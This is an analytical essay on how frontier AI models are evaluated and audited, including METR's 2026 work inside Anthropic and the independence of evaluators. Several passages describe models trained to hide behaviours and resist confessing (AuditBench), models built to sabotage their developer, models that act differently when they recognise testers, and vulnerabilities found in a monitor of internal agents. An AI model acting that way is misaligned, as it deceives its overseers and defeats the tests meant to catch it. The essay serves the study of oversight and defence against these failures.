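| Measurement instruments | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts | A trial in which only half the novices have the model, and a scoring guide |
| Measurements | Totals for a sample of answers | The difference in completion rates |

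To move from the first level to the second, the researchers choose a definition and say what observable things would count as evidence. They decide which groups to include and which patterns of language to count. They then build the instruments, which involves choosing who will identify those patterns. Sociolinguists may be best at spotting them, members of the groups have experience that others lack, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but need more training. To obtain measurements, the researchers also have to decide which answers to sample and what larger body of answers the sample represents. Finally, they check the result against the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach had set out.

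Separating the definition from the instruments lets more people join the argument. A disabled person who has never written code can object that the list of patterns leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". If a programming error drops one pattern from the total, an engineer can fix it without consulting anybody about the concept. The rule for adding up the counts also involves a judgment. If every pattern counts equally, an answer with three mild comparisons scores 3, while an answer that advocates treating people like animals scores 1.

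According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers tend to build tests without first defining precisely what they want to measure. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, left crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Tests of mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness, since some scores vary with how often particular numbers appear in the training data. Even copying requires a definition, and the choice could matter a great deal in a copyright dispute. Somebody has to decide whether a model has reproduced its training data when it repeats 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or only when it repeats 50, and whether a translation counts.

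One objection is that existing tests "kind of work" and everybody uses them. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer good enough now that companies use these systems for so many real purposes. Their framework doesn't specify when a measure is valid enough, and they admit that there is no definitive answer. Frontier-risk evaluators have no catastrophe to check their predictions against, but the framework suggests checks that don't need one, such as whether a score for hacking skill measures anything beyond general programming skill.

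### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 published benchmarks. It defined safety broadly, as preventing or reducing harm from AI, so the sample covers bias and toxic language as well as help with weapons.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of data | 186 | 89% |
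| Tests only for known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges and not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| States its own blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes degrees of harm | 36 | 17% |

Only two of the 210 benchmarks tested for unforeseen behaviour. One used language models to write new tests, and the other had several AI agents interact to check for problems such as herding, in which agents copy one another. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that graded harm by degree gave a principled reason for their scale.

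Engineers usually define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe. A pass-or-fail rate omits severity, and it gives the likelihood of harm only when combined with how often the tested situation arises. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer to 2% of the dangerous requests in a benchmark. If one in 1,000 requests to the first chatbot is dangerous, it will give about 200 harmful answers in ten million requests. If one in 100,000 requests to the second is dangerous, it will give about two. Yu and colleagues therefore want testers to combine failure rates with estimates of real use.

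This correction works better for common harms than for attacks. A determined attacker may send one dangerous request in thousands of versions, so its frequency among ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk. The percentages also describe only published benchmarks, which are one part of frontier-risk testing. METR's time-horizon tasks, for instance, let a model work through many steps and are mostly private. The study gives good reason to distrust a company that offers a high benchmark score as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how good the unpublished tests are.

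### Whether safety belongs to the model

Most of these benchmarks test a model on its own. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that such tests can rarely settle whether a model is safe. The essay appeared in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology.

Their main example is phishing, in which a deceptive email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email can be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline with a file attached. Only the file is malicious, and the model that wrote the email is never given it. To be sure of never helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading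 context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. They would keep red teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, but they want outsiders to lead it. A developer that built a powerful hacking system around its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attacks, which gives it a reason not to find out what the model can do. They apply the argument mainly to misuse and less strongly to bias and accidents. They also grant exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

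Shevlane and colleagues had already made the evaluators' case in 2023. They argued that rules based on "high-risk" uses are incomplete, because a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could cause harm even in a setting that seems low-risk. For example, if the retailer's model for ranking job applicants is also good at hacking, anyone who gains full access to it can use that skill. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply to the essay, takes a middle position. It holds that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

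The essay is right that nobody can discover a user's intent by examining a model, but it is less persuasive about ability. How well a model finds flaws in software varies with its tools, but evaluators can test that without knowing who will use the model. The argument also depends on a human adversary who hides their purpose from the model. If the danger is that a model will act on its own aims, nobody has hidden the purpose from it, and testing its inclinations is reasonable.

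In practice the two sides ask for similar evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond the tools people already have. They criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing a model with the internet as a source of information, when an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and equipment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, tells evaluators to specify who the attacker is, which obstacle the model removes, and what human help and physical constraints remain, so an evaluation that follows it describes a situation as well as a model.

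### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Evaluators can try only a small sample of what users will ask. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1−p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

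With 3,000 trials, p is about 0.001, or 0.1%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would produce in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passed all 3,000 trials might therefore still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, or it might never fail, and the test can't show which. A company could tolerate 1,000 rude replies, but not 1,000 sets of usable instructions for a nerve agent.

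The calculation can also overstate what the test shows, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 questions by changing a few words in 30 templates, and the model treats all questions from one template alike. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and a failure rate of nearly 10% remains plausible. The sample is even less representative of use by an attacker who searches for weak points.

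An auditor with the retailer's records doesn't have this problem, because the 2,000 applications make up the whole hiring round and the interview rates are facts about it. The auditor would need statistics only to judge whether chance could explain the gap, or whether the gap would recur next year.

For rare and severe failures, evaluators therefore look for evidence beyond a clean test record. One approach is a safety argument, which combines several kinds of evidence to show why a release would be acceptable. For example, a developer might add a monitor that stops 99% of harmful answers. If the model fails at most 1,000 times in a million uses, at most about ten failures would get through. But that holds only if the monitor catches the model's actual failures at the same rate, and an attack that fools the model may well fool the monitor too. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to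 share such justifications with auditors, regulators or the public, so that others could look for these gaps.

Researchers can also study how the model produces its answers. An AI agent may say it doesn't object to being shut down, but Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that this is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. They hoped researchers would learn to check how a model represents its goals and to detect when its answers misrepresent the information it has.

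### Searching for planted behaviour

Access to a model's internals has so far helped less than hoped, at least when an AI agent does the searching. To build AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was allowed ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

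| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes openings for the model to continue as its own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

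The three best tools don't use the model's internals. White-box tools, which do, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Training the models more heavily against confessing made them harder to audit, and tools that had helped on easier models often reduced success on these.

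These results weaken the claim that auditors need white-box access most, but they don't refute it. A tool that produced good clues when the researchers tested it alone could still fail to help the agent, which used some tools too little, had trouble telling clues from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A better investigator might get more from the same internals. The best black-box tools also need more than ordinary chat access, because the tester must control the format of the text the model receives, and a company would have to permit that.

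Human auditors still add something to automated audits. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that would sabotage its work and two harmless ones. The human auditor, working with an automated agent, put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The agent alone exposed only one of the saboteurs. The test was small, Anthropic was evaluating its own methods, and the saboteurs did not try to hide. The result is therefore evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but not much evidence about models that conceal their aims.

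### Models that recognise their testers

All these tests assume that a model treats the tester as it would anyone else. Fortune (2025) reported in October, citing Anthropic's system card, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A model can also respond to who the tester seems to be, which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, measured in August 2026.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the user's email address into the text that the model receives. Working from this fact, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues made up accounts for 280 identities in *User awareness in frontier models*. The identities fell into four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same affiliations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each identity gave Claude the same tasks. The design is close to that of the résumé experiments, which compared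 employers' responses to names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha".

The average differences were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known people in AI than with ordinary Americans. With the well-known people, it also put its chance of solving a hard problem 1.5 percentage points lower and marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. It refused borderline requests about equally often with both groups.

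A few names had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude treated borderline requests under her name as suspicious 7.3 points less often. For Emily Bender, the linguist who helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Claude treated such requests as suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves, and they think that almost certainly nobody designed the behaviour.

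The team then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence fell in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. When they repeated much of the full study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, well-known people in AI again had an effect, but the largest effects came from different individuals.

A model's written reasoning rarely reveals the difference. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of the reasoning records mentioned recognising the user. In a similar test, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned it in 30% of records, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%.

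Zhong and colleagues mostly measured models' replies to fixed questions, not their performance on critical tasks. An average shift of one or two points does not justify discarding existing evaluations. Such a shift matters more for rare failures, because a 0.1% limit on the failure rate from a known evaluator's 3,000 trials applies to other users only if the model responds to them in the same way.

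Paired testers kept their purpose secret so that people would not treat them differently. Frontier-risk evaluators can seldom do the same, because they test by invitation. They have to consider that a company may deliberately give them a better-behaved system, as Volkswagen did with its cars, and that a model may respond differently to a familiar name without anyone intending it.

Evaluators can partly deal with the second kind by removing or varying the names and email addresses that the model receives. But models can identify some authors from their writing style, and an artificial scenario may look like a test no matter who sends it. A test that uses only invented people and companies could also miss a model that behaves badly only towards real and powerful ones.

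Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors must also observe how a model behaves when nothing indicates a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, was not convinced by having people review random samples of AI conversations, because this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo's method is the better check on whether a model behaves differently outside tests, but it can't replace testing before release, because a sample of real conversations can include a catastrophic failure only after one has happened.

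## Outside evaluators move into the AI companies, 2026

An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves differently when it is being tested can look for other evidence, such as how the company's staff use the model, what the company's monitoring catches and what happened during training. The company holds all of this evidence. During 2026, several AI companies let small outside teams see some of it, on terms they negotiated with the evaluators.

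### What frontier auditors took from accountants

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing AI safety much as accountants audit listed companies. Each year an outside accountant examines a company's books, which contain information its competitors would like to have, and publishes an opinion on the accounts. Investors rely on that opinion without seeing the books. Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders would need experts to interpret AI companies' confidential details. They distrusted self-assessment, which has a poor record in other industries, and they didn't want to depend entirely on governments for the necessary expertise and speed.

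Their auditor would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or user data, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would choose the measures, whereas under the Digital Services Act the platform drafts the benchmarks. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

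Unlike a company's accounts for a past year, an AI system may change the week after it is audited. Each finding would therefore state the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically once an important one stopped being true. For example, a finding that a company monitors every tool its staff use to run a model would lapse when the company added an unmonitored tool. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals and after a major release or a serious incident, while software tracked whatever changes from day to day.

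### Four levels of assurance

An audit opinion is of little use to readers who can't tell how much checking the auditor did, so Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit adds | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Yes, as the best existing practice |
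| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

They recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general. These levels indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester receives. A tester could have a model's weights and still have to take the company's word about which model its staff were using.

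The levels differ in how an auditor would check, for example, a hypothetical claim that no employee can run the company's strongest model without monitoring. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the company's list of the others. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview engineers and read internal records to check whether the list was complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to find a system that the company was deliberately hiding, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing hardware.

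The lower end of the scale, AAL-1, openly includes audits in which the auditor relied on the company's statements for much of the evidence. A company could truthfully advertise such an audit, so the grade protects readers from audit washing only if they know what it means. It is therefore important that the audit report state the level and explain the reasoning.

### Independence and payment

Brundage and colleagues recommended compulsory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships and a waiting period for anyone moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction. They also proposed standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as X may have done when it replaced FTI. They recommended urgently exploring ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but did not make any one method a condition of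 auditing.

They also wanted a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have final approval of the AI body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them for the AI they buy, particularly for health and defence.

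Some co-authors work for organisations that could do these audits or profit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a commercial testing and certification firm. The proposals would bring such organisations more work, but the waiting periods would restrict whom they could hire.

### The terms of METR's four-company pilot

METR tried a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It examined risks from the AI agents the companies were using internally, and didn't tie the work to any model release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

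Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to the unedited reasoning those models produce before answering. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report.

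METR did not need the companies' approval to publish that report, although it had needed a company's approval under some earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

In return, METR allowed any company to leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If six companies started such a pilot and two left because they had alarming problems, the public report would describe only the four with reassuring results. The report could be accurate and still give readers too favourable a picture of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but the terms would have prevented outsiders from finding out if it had.

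The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it was selective about which redactions to contest. It admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, whereas *Gender Shades* had invited them. METR says it held back because it needed good working relationships with the companies.

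METR also tests companies' defences directly. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's AI news article *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

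### A correct conclusion with poor support

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the section did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger problem was that the argument considered only full automation. AI might greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work, and that could be dangerous too.

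METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

Anthropic planned to correct the section, so METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes. METR published both versions with an account of the differences and told readers to prefer the original. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists some private material METR had seen, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can't check that material, but they can see what kind of evidence METR had.

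### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

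Evaluators working inside an AI company can see risks that a team testing a finished model can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks, such as a model tampering with the training of its successor, arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo adds that no test of the final version could have caught that year's hacking incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

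This argument about timing is sound, but Apollo has an interest in it because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator and sells a monitoring product called Watcher.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and to publish reasoned conclusions about information it can't release. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable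 tests mattered as well as access.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. Such a firm could better afford to lose an audit client than a small non-profit could, but it also benefits when customers trust AI products. A ban on owning shares does not address an evaluator's financial need to keep a client or its interest in customers trusting AI.

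### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its first large study under the new arrangement, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and used about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR took no money from Anthropic but received free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data.

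The terms had changed since the spring.

| | Four-company pilot | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | METR could run the companies' most capable internal models | METR used records and interviews, and did not ask to try unreleased models |
| Redactions | METR mentioned only those it judged highly relevant | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on it |
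| Conclusions | The companies could not veto the public report | METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Companies' main freedom | To leave silently | To refuse individual requests |

The records showed, for example, the date each unreleased model became available to most employees, so METR could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Someone who watches only releases may not know that the next model is already helping to build the one after it.

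METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The estimate depended heavily on how METR did the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
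| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Most of the team settled on a speedup of about two times, partly because of non-public evidence, but said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its former speed would work at about 1.2 times its former speed without AI.

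In informal polls, employees gave a much higher average estimate, that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail. The news agency AP (2026) summarised METR's result as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than one about well-specified tasks.

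The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible but a lower one more likely. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

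### What the public could not read

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

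Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing an explanation of how to speed up AI research might bring on the acceleration that worries its readers. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material would help a competitor. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

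On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) called the redactions "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

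In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a reply sent the same day, Byrne (2026) accepted the case for not publishing the material and instead asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request addresses Anthropic's stated objection fairly well, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. The copy could still leak, and the politicians on the committee might need help interpreting technical evidence. But Brundage and colleagues had expected auditors to share complete reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators. If only the company and its chosen evaluator see the evidence, a mistake they both make could go unnoticed.

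### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord gave no dates. In early December the companies and a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

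| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

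All of these promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check. This could be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards early, but an auditor that helped write the standards would later be judging its own work.

Avani Desai, the CEO of Schellman, wrote in *Fortune* of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026). It is the right question, but Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain if companies had to use an accredited firm.

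The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Illinois has already made independent audits a legal requirement for large frontier developers. The law, signed in July 2026, requires an audit every year from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. How much the audits reveal will depend on the details of the requirements, as New York City's narrow hiring audits showed.

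### Friends, funders and free tokens

The harshest criticism of Anthropic's plan came before METR had published any results from it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not.

METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees have desks in the shared research centre where it works. SE Gyges adds financial connections. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation that METR split off from. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research organisation. An accounting firm with such connections to a client would probably have to turn down the work.

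METR refuses cash from AI companies but acknowledges that they give it free tokens. SE Gyges argues that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR can't easily do its job without them, because it needs to run the models it evaluates. Taking tokens from several competitors makes it less dependent on any one of them, but not on the industry as a whole. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not be operationally dependent on the company, and free tokens are at least a difficult case under that standard.

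The ties affected the November study too. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure and a second reviewer are reasonable precautions, but a waiting period like the one Brundage and colleagues recommended would have dealt with the problem sooner, by discouraging job offers to evaluators during an evaluation.

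METR's published reviews are the best evidence that it was not simply trying to please Anthropic. It called the company's February argument inadequate, caught a miscounted survey answer, and said that the August report could have been clearer about how close the company was to a factor of two. There is less evidence about whether METR would publish a seriously damaging conclusion, because in both reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The pilot's terms also show that the relationship can lead to smaller criticisms being softened or removed, even when a report's main finding stays the same.

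### Access that the company can withdraw

SE Gyges also says that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company that employs thousands. Half a person-year may be enough to roughly answer a single question about the speed of research, but it is nowhere near enough for the job Amodei described, which includes verifying safety practices and examining training across the company. Other evaluators can add staff, and auditors in every field work from samples, but a sample is reliable only if the auditor chooses it.

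Probably the most serious objection is that METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission. A bank can't ask its government supervisors to leave, but Anthropic can end METR's access or refuse a request, and it did something close to that during the November study. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR reported what had happened, so the public at least learned that the check had not been completed.

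METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This risk can influence an evaluator even if nobody threatens it. If a company ends the arrangement over a blunt report, the evaluator loses the chance to find something worse later, so an honest evaluator may hold back on small points. Ending the arrangement would cause the company some embarrassment, particularly after praising it in public, but this deters the company least when the evaluator is about to publish something more embarrassing.

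Anthropic could reduce the problem by contract, for example by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting a neutral third party rule on disputed redactions. A law like the one in Illinois goes further by requiring the company to have an auditor even if it disliked the last one, though it would still matter who chose the replacement.

### Whether there is anything to audit yet

In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own opinion in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), doubted that "auditing" is the right word because the science of losing control of AI is too young. She writes that companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models merely to do well on the existing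 tests.

Her argument weakens the comparison with accounting where it matters most. Investors can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the books because accountants follow shared rules, face penalties for breaking them and know roughly what a false entry looks like. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about how much Anthropic had accelerated, and they had no shared rules to settle the question. Without such rules, other experts need to see the evidence so they can argue about it and eventually write the rules, so redacting a few figures does more harm in this field than in a mature profession.

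Brundage and colleagues would still be right that some evidence must stay secret, and waiting for a mature science before letting outside evaluators in would leave companies to judge themselves for years. The two positions are compatible if evaluators describe most of their present work as research, publish as much of it as they safely can, and keep the word "audit" for claims they can verify. So far, they can verify whether a company's monitor covers a particular system, but not whether the company's next model is safe.

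### When an evaluation helps the company

Outside evaluation can also speed up AI development and deployment. Brundage and colleagues list among its benefits "more confident investment in and deployment of frontier AI". A hesitant hospital may buy an AI system once an auditor has approved the developer's safety practices, and an investor may accept more risk. For anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast, this is a drawback. Engineers may also learn from evaluators' tests where a model is weak, and legislators may decide from an evaluator's good opinion that stricter rules are unnecessary. AI Now had made a similar complaint about algorithm audits.

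How much this matters depends on what an evaluator finds and who can act on it. In its November study, METR said that Anthropic was accelerating and that AI was probably the main reason, which did not make the company look cautious. The study gave Byrne's committee grounds to demand more, and White mentioned both the findings and Amodei's call for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves in the same letter. Without such studies, the case for a limit would rest largely on what the companies chose to say about their own speed. But a customer or legislator who hears only that independent evaluators work inside a company may be reassured before those evaluators have reached any conclusion.
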